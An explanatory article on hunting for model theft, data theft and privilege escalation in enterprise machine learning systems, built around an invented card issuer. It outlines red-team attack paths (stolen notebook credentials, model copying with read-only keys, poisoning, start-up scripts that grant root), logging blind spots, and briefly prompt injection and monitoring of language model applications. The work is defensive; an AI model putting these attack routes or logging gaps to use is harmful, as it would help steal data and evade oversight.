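# Threat hunting for data theft, model theft and privilege escalation in enterprise machine learning environments

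## What an enterprise machine learning environment contains and why thieves want it

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers run a training program that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit past data. A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the plan of calculations that uses them. An enterprise machine learning environment is the set of notebooks, computing instances, data stores, registries and serving systems that an organisation uses to build and run its models. Banks use these environments to detect fraud, hospitals to read medical images, and car makers to develop driver assistance. The environment holds the training data and the trained models, mostly as ordinary files that many people and programs can open.

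In threat hunting, analysts search for intruders that existing alerts have not detected. In a machine learning environment, they look for someone gathering permissions or copying data and models out of the company. This is difficult because honest data scientists also read large amounts of data and open many model files, often at odd hours and through automated jobs.

### From card payments to a fraud score

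Tarnside Cards is an invented company that issues payment cards and wants to block fraudulent purchases. Its fraud model receives the details of a purchase and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The raw data sits in a data lake, a shared store that keeps many kinds of data in their original form, usually in cloud object storage (whole files, each under its own name, reached over a network). Tarnside's lake contains five years of purchases, customers' addresses, device identifiers and the disputed payments that later proved to be fraud. The data engineers and the nightly import job can read nearly all of it. The job runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own permissions. The data scientists can read the whole fraud area and a good part of the marketing area, because someone once thought that shopping habits might help.

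A data scientist at Tarnside does most of her work in a notebook, a web page where she writes and runs code in short pieces and sees the resulting table or chart beneath each one. The notebook runs with her permissions or those of an attached service identity, so whoever takes control of it can read whatever those permissions allow. Passwords also accumulate in notebooks. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out at clients' request. In one scenario, a data scientist's notebook contained, in plain text, the login for the server that tracked the company's models.

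Training on five years of purchases needs more computing power than a notebook has, so she sends the job to a computing instance, a machine that Tarnside rents from a cloud provider for the duration of the job. The instance fetches the training code from the company's code repository and the data from the lake, using a service identity that needs permission to read both and write the results. The instance may also hold other credentials. According to Hawkins, environment variables, which are settings that every program on the machine can read, often include credentials for other training systems or company data lakes.

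Each training run produces model artefacts, which include the weights, the configuration and a packaged model ready for use. They go to the artefact store, which is usually cloud object storage again. The whole data science team can read the store because its members compare one another's runs. The training jobs, the deployment program and the storage administrators can read it too. Tarnside's fraud model is a 40-megabyte file, too small to trigger an alarm on large transfers.

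After sixty runs, the team enters the best model in the model registry, the catalogue that tracks model versions and points to their files. Nearly everyone who builds on the models can read the registry, but only a few people can approve a new version. An intruder can use the registry to find which of several hundred files in the artefact store contains the model used to protect real payments.

The last part of the environment is the serving endpoint, the network address where Tarnside's payment application sends each purchase and gets back a score. The endpoint's service identity has to read the model file, but the payment application only needs permission to request scores. A caller who collects enough scores can still train an imitation of the model, because they carry some information about it.

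### Why data scientists hold broad access

Data scientists tend to have broad access to data because they can't tell which columns predict fraud, for example, until they test them, and they would get little done if they had to request each table separately. They also need old data and artefacts to repeat earlier experiments. Companies tend to grant permissions to teams rather than projects, and rarely revoke them later.

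*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations (MLOps, the practice of automating every step from data to live service), adds two reasons. The first is that competition pushes firms to deploy quickly, and security gets too little attention. The second is that MLOps deliberately connects people and tools that used to be separate, so a single misconfiguration can expose credentials for many other systems. The survey cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI, where the security firm SpiderSilk showed that one misconfiguration had exposed credentials and, through them, the company's code repositories.

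Read-only access is enough for theft, although administrators often treat it as safe. Hawkins copied a model from Amazon's machine learning service, SageMaker, with credentials that allowed only reading in SageMaker and in the storage behind it. A thief who takes over an ordinary data scientist's account at Tarnside may therefore need no further permissions, and a hunter who looks only for privilege escalation would miss the theft.

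### Theft, escalation, poisoning and sabotage

Dataset theft means copying data out of the organisation's control without its consent, whether the data is raw records in the lake or a cleaned table that a team prepared for training. Model theft means taking a model without consent, either by copying the artefact or by querying the serving endpoint many times and training a substitute on the outputs. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those the intruder started with. It does the company no harm by itself, but it often determines how much a thief can reach. Exfiltration is the step that completes a theft by moving the data out of the organisation's control.

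Poisoning a model and disrupting its service are different harms from theft. A fraud ring steals nothing when it slips mislabelled purchases into Tarnside's training data so that the next model lets the ring's purchases through. A saboteur who floods the endpoint with requests until it stops answering also steals nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes much the same distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The taxonomy separates privacy compromise (leaking restricted information) from integrity violation (making a model perform wrongly) and availability breakdown (denying service to users). "Privacy" here covers a model's weights and architecture as well as personal records.

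The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. This creates a gap that matters for hunters, since the taxonomy covers imitating the fraud model through its answers but not copying the 40-megabyte file with a stolen password. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft revision, is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

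Permissions also help distinguish theft from poisoning. Hawkins needed both read and write access to storage to poison the SageMaker model. Poisoning therefore leaves records of changes, whereas theft mostly leaves records of reads. But an attacker may do both. Hawkins stole the model before poisoning it, so a hunter who finds an altered model file has good reason to check who downloaded it earlier.

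Two cases test these definitions. In the first, Tarnside's data scientist resigns to join a competitor and, in her last week, copies the fraud model to a private drive. She has been allowed to open that file for three years. She used no stolen password and gained no new permission, and the read looks the same in the logs as her weekly reads. It is still model theft, because the company let her open the file for work, not take it with her. The theft happens when the copy leaves the company's control. How a court would see it depends on her contract and the country. Access control cannot prevent this theft, because she needs to read the file to do her job. Defenders can learn almost nothing from the read itself, but the copy's destination and timing might stand out.

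In the second case, the thief takes only the model and never touches the data lake. Weights can retain traces of the records they were trained on. NIST lists attacks that exploit this by reconstructing training data, inferring whether a given record was in the training set, or extracting passages of training data from generative models. Cryptographic protection during training does not rule out these attacks. How much data an attacker can recover depends on the kind of model. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, typically keeps some of its training examples in the model file. A language model that Tarnside had adapted on customers' complaint letters might repeat names and account numbers. A compact fraud scorer would probably reveal much less. Stealing any of these models may therefore also be dataset theft. Tarnside would have to test what data can be recovered from its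 own copy of the model before telling a regulator that no customer data had left the company.

### The people who watch and the people who test

The blue team are the defenders who monitor systems, hunt for threats and respond to attacks. In a larger company, many of them work in a security operations centre, a unit that receives alerts around the clock and decides which to investigate. Their main tool is a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from laptops, login systems, cloud accounts and applications in one searchable place. It also runs detection rules, which are stored queries that raise an alert automatically.

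The red team are authorised testers who act as intruders. They may be employees or outsiders, such as Hawkins's group. Sometimes the red team and the defenders run a purple-team exercise, in which they work openly together and check after each step what the logs recorded and who noticed.

Tarnside's most likely weakness is a gap in responsibility between two teams. The data platform group runs the machine learning environment and the security operations centre monitors the company, and each may assume that the other has turned on logging of who reads which stored file. If neither has, the SIEM has no record of file reads to search. Even with those logs, an analyst who sees one account open two hundred model files at three in the morning cannot know without asking that a scheduled comparison job does this every Tuesday.

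### The ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues

Red and blue teams need common names for what an intruder does, and they usually take them from ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is a goal, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way of reaching it. A red team can use the technique codes to state exactly what it did, and a blue team can check which of those steps its rules would catch. The current release, version 20, came out on 13 October 2026. Its enterprise part has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and the new material includes techniques that concern AI.

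ATLAS is ATT&CK's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say a separate catalogue is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some attack paths that AI introduces. Their project moved ATLAS to monthly releases and began work on rehearsing its attacks. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, including Privilege Escalation, Collection and Exfiltration. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on a particular model. Lateral Movement, the use of access to one system to reach another, was added only in October 2025. Its description lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may move to.

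Under Exfiltration, ATLAS has these entries:

| Entry | What leaves, and how |
|---|---|
| AML.T0024, Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Private information, through queries to a model; the parent of the next three entries |
| AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership | The fact that a given record was in the training data |
| AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model | Training data, reconstructed from the confidence scores that the model returns |
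| AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | A working imitation, trained on the model's answers |
| AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Model files, datasets and other information, by ordinary network intrusion |
| AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt | The standing instructions that a company gives its language model |
| AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage | Sensitive data that crafted prompts draw out of a language model or its connected sources |
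| AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering | Data hidden in an image or link that the user's program fetches when it displays an answer |
| AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data sent out by the tools that an AI agent can operate |

Most of these entries concern theft through a model's inputs and outputs. The departing data scientist and the intruder with a stolen password both fall under AML.T0025, which has a two-sentence description that refers readers to ATT&CK. A team needs both catalogues because ATLAS describes attacks on a chatbot in detail but has only one short entry that covers copying the team's most valuable file.

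MITRE also rates how well established each technique is: "realized" (a real attacker has used it), "demonstrated" (testers have shown it on a realistic system) or "feasible" (it has worked in research). Ordinary file theft and model extraction are both rated "realized". Membership inference and model inversion are rated "feasible", so for those two methods, the worry about memorised customer records is based on research rather than known crimes.

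### What the thieves are after

Training data are expensive to collect and label, and the skill needed to turn them into a good model is expensive too. A thief who has the model can use it without paying its owner or adapt it into a competing product, which MITRE classifies as AI Intellectual Property Theft. For a company like Tarnside, the data are probably a more attractive target than the model, because people with no interest in machine learning can use or sell card and address records.

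Thieves can also use copies for extortion. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, reports on RAID-AI, a framework that organisations can use to assess how prepared they are for ransomware attacks on AI systems. The development of such frameworks shows that defenders expect extortion, but not how often extortionists have attempted it.

Some thieves want a model so they can evade it. Hawkins names fraud detection and malware classification as the applications where knowledge of the model helps most. A fraud ring with a copy of Tarnside's model could test thousands of imaginary purchases on its own machines until it found a pattern that scores as harmless, and only then use a real card. MITRE notes that this offline testing is hard to detect. In one of its case studies, researchers at the firm Skyld recovered model files from the Google Photos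 app for Android, which gave them full knowledge of the models. MITRE says the files could enable someone to craft images that the models would misread, but it does not report that the researchers did so.

Other intruders want credentials or computing time rather than the model. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, examine attacks on AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet, including attacks through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many models. The attackers harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. At Tarnside the credentials would matter more than the stolen computing time, because a key taken from a gateway or a training machine may also open the data lake. An analyst who finds mining software on a computing instance should therefore check what the instance's service identity could read and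 what it did read before closing the case.

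## Threat hunting and the records it depends on

Bianco's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* defines threat hunting as "any manual or machine-assisted process" for finding security incidents that the organisation's automated detection systems missed. Under this definition, hunters can use any amount of software, but a detection rule is not hunting because it is part of the automated detection whose misses they are trying to find.

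Suppose Tarnside has a detection rule that raises an alert when anyone turns off logging. An analyst who looks into one of these alerts is doing alert handling. If she confirms that an intruder turned off logging, locks his account and works out what he took, she is doing incident response, which begins once an incident is known or strongly suspected. If no alert has come in and she spends three days going through the records of who opened the fraud model, she is hunting.

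When a hunt finds nothing, the hunter often can't tell whether there was no thief or the search was bad. A red team creates suspicious activity itself and knows exactly what it copied and when, so the company can check whether the search would have found the copying.

Bianco works with the software company Splunk, whose products many security operations centres use to search their logs. Splunk's *Turning Hunts Into Detections with PEAK* says the main purpose of hunting is to improve security over time, chiefly by turning what hunters learn into automatic detection. It calls finding incidents "more like a helpful side effect", whereas Bianco's definition suggests that the point is to catch people. Tarnside's hunters might well discover on their first hunt that nobody records reads of the artefact store. That would be useful to know, especially before a theft.

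### Three kinds of hunt

PEAK stands for "Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge". Hunters prepare by choosing a topic, researching it and planning the search. They execute the plan by gathering and analysing data, then act on the results by documenting them, automating what they can and telling the people concerned. PEAK succeeds a 2015 model that Bianco helped write at the company Sqrrl. According to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*, he later faulted the older model for ignoring preparation and said that hunts based on hypotheses are not enough on their own.

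PEAK has three types of hunt. In a hypothesis-driven hunt, the hunter makes a specific guess about what an intruder may be doing and looks for evidence for or against it. In a baseline hunt, she works out what normal activity looks like and investigates departures from it. In a model-assisted hunt, she uses machine learning to find activity that resembles known attacks or differs from known good behaviour.

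### One hypothesis, from wording to rule

"Someone may be stealing our models" is a topic for a hunt but not yet a hypothesis, because no search that Tarnside could finish would refute it. Bianco's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* narrows the topic of data exfiltration to the theft of financial data through one network protocol. Tarnside might similarly narrow its topic to "An intruder is using the training jobs' service identity to copy released fraud models from the artefact store to a machine outside our cloud network."

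Bianco then asks for the actor, behaviour, location and evidence (ABLE). The actor can stay open here, since both a fraud ring and a competitor might want the model. The behaviour is copying released model files with a service identity, and the location is the artefact store. The evidence is a record of each file read, including the account and source network address. A read from an address that doesn't belong to Tarnside is suspicious.

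The hunter uses the model registry to find which of the several hundred files are released fraud models (say, twelve), and the artefact store's data-plane log to find who read them over the past 60 days. The registry lists models by version and the log lists files by storage path, so she has to match the two before she can search. Her query selects every successful read of the twelve files, counts the reads for each combination of account and address, and lists the combinations with the fewest reads first.

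Suppose she gets 5,200 reads and 31 combinations. The deployment program and the training jobs, all inside Tarnside's network, account for 27 of them, and data scientists using the company's remote-access service account for three more. In the last, the training jobs' identity read one file, once, from a home broadband address on a Sunday evening. She passes this to the incident response team at once, as Bianco advises for any likely malicious activity. They find that a contractor had copied the identity's key to his own laptop to investigate a failed job. Nobody had meant to steal anything, but the key, which opens the artefact store, had been on the laptop for five weeks.

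The new detection rule is narrower than the query and raises an alert when the training jobs' identity reads a released model from an address outside Tarnside's network. It matches once in the same 60 days, so it can go into the SIEM. The original search for rare combinations would make a poor rule, because every new employee or office creates new ones. Splunk ranks the possible products of a hunt by how much human attention they need, from reports at the bottom, through dashboards and analytic programs, to automatic rules at the top. The search for rare combinations could become a weekly report.

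Bianco suggests that a hunter who finds nothing within a set time, such as three days, may conclude that the activity is "probably not happening". That conclusion is reasonable only if the logs would have recorded the activity. Even with such logs, if the hunter had found nothing, her result would have covered only twelve files, one service identity and 60 days. It would not have ruled out theft through a data scientist's account.

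### Baselines and models

A baseline hunt suits a data source that nobody has examined before, which is probably true of the access logs in most machine learning environments. Splunk's *Baseline Hunting with the PEAK Framework* recommends using 30 to 90 days of data for most sources and grouping similar systems together. The hunter writes a data dictionary that explains each important field in the log. She works out typical values and how the fields relate to one another, such as logins rising at the start of the working day. Then she investigates the outliers and lists the ones that turn out to be harmless. At Tarnside, that list would include the Tuesday job that opens two hundred model files at three in the morning.

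A common test for outliers is the z-score, the distance of a value from the average measured in standard deviations. Hunters often investigate anything beyond two or three. But a large outlier also inflates the average and the standard deviation. If a data scientist opens 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 12 model files on nine days and 200 on the tenth, the average is 29.2 and the standard deviation is about 60. The tenth day then has a z-score of only 2.8, which a threshold of three would miss.

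A practitioner's guide by brandontlyons, *The Detection Engineering Baseline*, uses medians instead. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of the distances from the median, and the modified score is

0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

The constant makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In the Tarnside example, the median is 10.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so the tenth day scores about 85, above the guide's threshold of 3.5. In the guide's own test, this method flagged only a bulk data access that the author had planted.

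Counting reads this way will not catch someone who copies a single model, because that only raises the day's total from, say, ten to eleven. A baseline also includes any theft already under way when the hunter made it. Splunk's *Observability Meets Security* warns hunters not to assume that what is normal now is safe.

Model-assisted hunting needs more skill and upkeep than simpler methods, and Splunk's *Model-Assisted Threat Hunting (M-ATH) with the PEAK Framework* advises hunters to use it only where those methods aren't accurate enough. Its worked example is malware that contacts its operators through internet addresses made from dictionary words. Hunters can train a classifier to detect these because researchers have large collections of both malicious and legitimate addresses. Tarnside has no such collection of model thefts. It could still use clustering, which groups similar accounts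 without labelled examples, and might notice a service identity that has begun to behave like a person browsing files. An analyst would then have to find out why. Tarnside's data scientists could build the tool, but it would also examine their own activity.

### What each kind of log records

Following one intruder shows how the kinds of log differ. He signs in to Tarnside with a data scientist's stolen password, and the identity log records the account, the time, the address and perhaps the device. He then uses her notebook to run a program that searches for saved credentials. If Tarnside monitors the machine running the notebook, a host log records the program and maybe the files it opened. Next, he starts a training job in a container, which is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. The container platform's log records which bundle started and under which service identity.

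Next he lists the entries in the model registry. This normally appears in a control-plane log, which records administrative actions. When he reads the fraud model's file, only the artefact store's data-plane log records which file he read. Finally he sends the copy to a server abroad. A network log may show the two addresses and the amount of data, but usually not its contents, because the connection is encrypted.

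Any one of these records could have an innocent explanation. The hunter has to join them by account, machine and time to detect a theft, and if the data-plane record is missing, she can't tell what the thief took.

The large cloud platforms leave that record off by default. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail, the logging service for Amazon's cloud, does not record reads and writes of stored files unless customers ask for it, and it charges extra to do so. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that Data Access logs are off by default because they can become very large, except those for BigQuery, its analytics database. Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* says that Azure customers have to create a separate setting for each resource whose logs they want to collect. Administrative logs are on by default on all three.

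| Platform | Administrative actions | Reads of stored files |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | On; searchable for 90 days in each region, longer if the customer sets up its own store | Off; the customer chooses where to keep them and for how long |
| Google Cloud | Changes always on; 400 days | Off except for BigQuery; 30 days by default, adjustable in a project from 1 to 3,650 days |
| Azure | On; 90 days unless exported | Off; the customer chooses where to keep them and for how long |

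The retention periods come from AWS, Google Cloud and, for Azure's administrative log, the security company Trend Micro.

Some details behind these defaults can mislead a hunter. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?* explains that CloudTrail's event history never contains reads of stored files, even after a customer has paid to record them. A hunter who sees plenty of other activity there may wrongly conclude that file reads are being logged. To find those reads, she has to query the stored logs. On Azure, a new storage account starts without read logging even if every older account has it. For ordinary file storage, she needs the StorageRead category, which Microsoft lists separately from the categories for writing and deleting.

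Google Cloud's always-on log covers changes to configuration and metadata, but reading them counts as data access. An intruder who lists the models in a registry without changing anything may therefore leave no record by default. Google Cloud also writes no audit logs for resources that an administrator has opened to the public, so if someone exposes a folder of training data by mistake, turning on read logging won't reveal who downloaded it. Even where the records exist, a hunter with only the ordinary log viewer role can't see data access entries in the default log store, and could easily mistake empty results for a lack of activity.

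Suppose a thief copies Tarnside's fraud model in March and the company finds it for sale in October. Without read logs, Tarnside can't establish which account opened the file, whether the thief took it from the artefact store, or whether he also opened the customers' addresses. Turning on the logs in October won't recover the records from March. Tenable, another security company, says that without Azure's resource logs it would be impossible to tell which entities had accessed a data store. An identity log might still show an odd sign-in, which would give Tarnside an account to suspect, but the company would probably have to treat everything that account could read as stolen.

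Short retention leads to the same result. Tenable recommends keeping these logs for at least two years because enterprises take 240 days on average to detect an intrusion. That is a general figure and may not fit model theft. Still, seven months after the March theft, a company that had relied on the default periods would also have lost AWS's and Azure's administrative records and any file reads in Google Cloud's 30-day store. Thirty days is also the shortest baseline period Splunk recommends.

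Read logging is expensive because training jobs can open the same files millions of times. AWS lets customers record only selected events, so Tarnside could log every read of the artefact store and the customer tables while leaving out temporary files. It would then have no record of reads of the excluded files, so the data platform group, who know which folders contain copies of customer data under other names, should help decide what to exclude.

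### Why ordinary machine learning work looks like an attack

Even with complete logs, a hunter has to distinguish theft from legitimate work that leaves nearly the same records. For example, a training run and a thief copying the data both read five years of purchases from beginning to end. The log entries for these reads may be identical, and only what happens to the data afterwards differs. Training jobs also often run at night, after the day's data has arrived, so activity at unusual hours is weak evidence that a service identity is being misused.

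Data scientists also install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public collections. Installing one downloads unfamiliar programs from the internet and runs them, which is roughly what an intruder's tools do. A rule that flags every new program might be useful in the accounts department, but on a training machine it would raise an alert whenever somebody tried a new method.

Some computing instances exist for only an hour. By the time a hunter looks, the machine is gone and its address may belong to another job. She can't examine what ran there unless the host log went to a central store while the machine was running. The service identity may not show who ran the job either, because forty data scientists might submit jobs under the same one. The storage log then shows only that "training-job" read the customer table, and she has to find the job number in the scheduler's records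 to learn who started it. If the scheduler doesn't keep job numbers, she can trace the job only to the shared account.

Microsoft's published hunts for AI services show how easily rules of this kind match normal work. In *The invisible attack surface*, Raae_ and Chavarria (2025) provide a query for heavy use of language models at weekends or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. It flags an account that makes at least 500 such requests in 30 days, or uses at least 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). An approved job that summarises complaints overnight could reach 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words, in one night. They justify the query on the grounds that scripts, unlike people, don't sleep, but most scripts at Tarnside are legitimate, so the query would find automation whether or not anyone had authorised it.

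The query also contains a mistake that would flag ordinary office hours. It estimates each person's time zone by assuming their busiest hour is 2 p.m. local time, but applies the correction in the wrong direction. In winter, 2 p.m. in New York is 7 p.m. in universal time. The query adds five hours instead of subtracting them, so it records the employee as working at midnight. Raae_ and Chavarria do warn that the time zone is an approximation and needs checking. A hunter who tested the query on a few colleagues with known working hours would soon notice the error.

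Another of their queries does try to recognise legitimate automation. It gives a low risk rating to an account that sends many requests an hour from one address, through one application, with few unusually large requests. This should remove a lot of noise, but a stolen service key used on a single machine can produce the same pattern, so an analyst shouldn't close a case on that rating alone.

### When almost every match is harmless

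The effect of these resemblances on a detection rule is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 200 people at Tarnside use the machine learning environment, and that a rule matches whenever someone reads an unusually large amount of data in a day. Each person triggers it through honest work on two days a month. Over two years that makes

200 × 2 × 24 = 9,600 false matches.

Suppose also that one theft takes place in those two years and the rule catches it. The rule has then detected every theft, but only about 1 in 9,600 matches is a theft. Analysts would receive 13 matches a day and, at ten minutes each, would spend 1,600 hours on them over the two years. They would probably stop looking carefully long before the match for the theft arrived.

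This is the base-rate problem. When thefts are rare, even a rule that seldom flags any one person wrongly produces mostly false matches. The usual remedy is to add a condition. For example, the rule could also require that the data go to a destination the account has never used before. If only 1 in 500 harmless matches meets this condition, about 19 of the 9,600 false matches remain. If the theft meets it too, analysts get about 20 alerts in two years, including the one for the theft. That is roughly one alert every five weeks, so they have time to spend a day on each.

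The improvement depends on how much more often thieves meet the condition than honest staff do. In odds form,

odds after = odds before × (share of thefts that meet it / share of harmless matches that meet it).

If every theft meets the condition, the ratio is 1 / (1/500) = 500, and the odds rise from 1 in 9,600 to about 1 in 19. If only half of thefts meet it, the ratio falls to 250 and the odds are about 1 in 38. The workload is still manageable, but the company misses half of its thefts.

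If the thief doesn't meet the condition, the analysts still receive and clear the 19 false alerts, and nothing in the results shows that the condition removed the theft. Tarnside will see the saving in analysts' time within a week but may never discover the missed theft. It can measure how often harmless matches meet the condition from its own logs, but it has hardly any thefts from which to measure how often thefts do. It has to estimate that from published cases and red-team exercises.

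The 1 in 500 figure can also change. If Tarnside moves its training data to a new storage area, everyone's data goes to a new destination in the same week, and the rule may produce more alerts in those few days than in the previous two years.

One condition is rarely enough. If the data scientist who leaves for a competitor had backed up her work to the same private drive for months, the destination would not be new and the rule would not flag her. A search for large reads by people in their last month of employment would find her, but it would miss an intruder who had stolen the password of someone who was staying. If a tenth of the 200 staff leave each year, that is 40 people over two years and, at two matches each, 80 false matches. Together, the two searches produce about 100 false matches in two years, roughly one a week, and cover both the departing employee and the intruder.

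Cisco describes another approach, risk-based alerting, in which a weak match raises the risk score of an account or machine but doesn't alert an analyst by itself. Several matches together can trigger one alert. This works best when the signals have separate causes. At Tarnside, one ordinary training job may produce four warnings because it reads data in bulk, at night, on a new machine, with a newly installed package. Adding their scores counts one event as four pieces of evidence. Before setting the scores, a hunter should check how often the signals occur together in normal work.

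### The case for monitoring language model applications as whole systems

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) want companies to monitor far more than logins and file reads in applications where a large language model (LLM) interprets requests, retrieves documents and operates other software. They argue that all complex software has defects and that language models add failures nobody can eliminate or formally rule out, so companies should treat security failures as a normal operating condition. The researchers see the lack of suitable monitoring, more than any shortage of model capability, as the main barrier to trustworthy use.

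The proposal is modeled on endpoint detection and response, the established practice of monitoring computers continuously and acting when something looks wrong. It divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the delivered answer, and covers 14 categories of threat. For each attack method, it lists the records to collect and the patterns to look for. It also covers how to rank alerts, trace an incident back to its cause and contain it.

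They also explain why they consider existing defences insufficient. Red teaming is periodic and covers the attacks that testers have thought of. Guardrails, which are filters and rules placed around a model, examine single inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, so they may miss an attack spread over several stages. Training a model to behave safely will never work perfectly. These points are hard to dispute, and they support some monitoring after deployment. They don't establish how much monitoring a company needs or whether the listed signals would find real attacks. The paper states a position and reports no experiments, detection rates or false-alarm rates.

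The premise that attacks on language models are too subtle and dependent on context for ordinary monitoring to catch is plausible for prompt injection but much less true of copying weights. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so the login may be valid and every program may be running as designed. Copying weights is a file read like any other. For theft by insiders or through misconfigured access, Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend fairly conventional signals: registry downloads too large to be catalogue entries, unusual promotions of model versions, and a jump in outgoing traffic after someone opens a model file. A company can collect all of these without inspecting prompts. Copying Tarnside's small model would not cause a jump in traffic, but a list of who had downloaded it would still help.

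Zhang and colleagues also write that dedicated detection and response for these applications doesn't exist, but part of what they call for was on sale before they published. Three months earlier, Raae_ and Chavarria had described a Microsoft product that captures prompts and model responses as evidence for alerts and links them with records of logins, devices and cloud activity. The product covers less than the 14 categories, and the description doesn't show that it detects attacks reliably.

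The larger difficulty is the low base rate of attacks. Zhang and colleagues' scheme contains 43 attack methods and more than a hundred signals. If a hundred signals each misfired once a week, analysts would receive about 14 false alerts a day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate complex instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones, and that stricter detection makes an application harder to use. They propose running fixed checks that need little computing on everything, and using a language model for slower analysis only of risky or ambiguous cases. This saves computing time, but whether it also saves analysts' time depends on how many harmless cases get through the fixed checks, which a company would have to measure on its own traffic.

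Many companies can't collect some of the signals. For example, one signal comes from tracking a model's internal states during a conversation to see whether it is drifting away from its safety instructions, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those states. Zhang and colleagues concede that rigorous audit logging is infeasible when outsiders can see only a model's inputs and outputs, and they call on cloud providers to offer controlled access to more information.

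Collecting everything also gives attackers something new to steal, because a log of complete prompts and answers may contain customers' names, card numbers and business secrets. The paper's examples include a travel application that writes card details into its logs in plain text. Tarnside would have to remove such sensitive details before storing the logs, restrict who can read them, and record each time someone does.

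For the thefts that concern Tarnside most, the paper's scope matters more than any of these objections. It covers threats that arise after deployment and are specific to applications built on language models. It excludes attacks during training and vulnerabilities in conventional software, so it omits most of the route from a data scientist's notebook to the data lake. Tarnside's fraud scorer isn't a language model, so it also falls outside the scope. If the company later builds a complaints assistant on a language model, it will have good reason to record which documents the assistant retrieves, for whom, and what it does with them. Tarnside should first log reads of the artefact store and the customer tables, because a thief can already copy those files and the default settings wouldn't record it.

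## Privilege escalation through notebooks, service identities and model files

An intruder who takes over a data scientist's account at Tarnside can copy the fraud model immediately, but many intruders start with less access. Suppose an intruder has the password of a junior marketing analyst, whose account can open shared notebooks and read a small sample of purchases but cannot read the customer tables or the artefact store.

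### Escalation, lateral movement and broad permissions

In a shared notebook he might find a key for the training jobs' service identity, which can read every purchase. Using it would be privilege escalation, because he would gain permissions that the analyst doesn't have. He might instead use the analyst's password to sign in to Tarnside's reporting tool and see the same sample. That would be lateral movement without escalation, because he would reach another system but couldn't read anything new. Or he might discover that the analyst's account can read the customer tables after all, because an administrator once gave the whole marketing group access for a single campaign. He would then gain no new permissions, because he would be using one that Tarnside had granted too broadly.

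A single step can be both lateral movement and escalation, for example when an attacker reaches a training machine whose service identity can read the data lake. A step is escalation if it lets the attacker do anything he couldn't do before.

Escalation usually involves switching to another identity or changing a permission, and lateral movement involves signing in to a second system. Identity and control-plane logs normally record these events. When someone uses a broad permission, however, the only traces are reads, which appear in data-plane logs. The large cloud platforms leave these logs off by default, so Tarnside would do better to find and remove broad permissions in advance than to rely on catching someone using them.

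### Credentials left in notebooks

An intruder who can open a notebook can steal any credential saved in it. In Hawkins's notebook scenario, the intruder entered by phishing, took a data scientist's Azure login from her workstation, and used a password in her notebook to reach the server for MLflow, the program that tracked the company's models. This was lateral movement, because the password was hers and gave him only the access she already had. It would have been privilege escalation if a colleague with administrator rights had once fixed something in the notebook and left his own password there.

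A log may record that someone opened the notebook, but not that they noticed a password in it. The first useful record usually appears when they use the password from an address or program that is new to the account. For MLflow, Hawkins recommends starting the server with extra logging options and sending the logs to the SIEM, where analysts can search for requests that list models or download their files.

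Credentials can also end up outside the company. Two of Hawkins's other attacks began with Amazon keys that he says were in an organisation's public code repositories. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX, a framework for AI agents, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to identify themselves. Agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. Automated searches like these probably leave companies less time to revoke a key they have published by mistake. A hunter can run the same kind of search on Tarnside's notebooks and repositories and revoke any credentials she finds.

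### Start-up scripts on notebook machines

In Amazon's SageMaker, a lifecycle configuration is a script that runs when a notebook machine starts. Administrators use these scripts for jobs such as installing packages. Hawkins showed that an intruder can use one to take over the machine. This built on earlier work by Or Azarzar, who did it by hand through Amazon's web interface.

The intruder needs a key with full administrative access to SageMaker, whereas read-only permissions were enough to copy a model. He stops a notebook machine, attaches his own script and restarts it. The script runs as root, the account with unlimited rights on that machine, and gives him remote control. He can then look for training code, data and credentials in scripts and environment variables.

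Hawkins calls this lateral movement. It is also privilege escalation if the machine can reach data or systems that the intruder couldn't reach before. For example, a key that administers SageMaker may not give access to Tarnside's customer tables, but the notebook's service identity might.

The attack leaves five events in the control-plane log:

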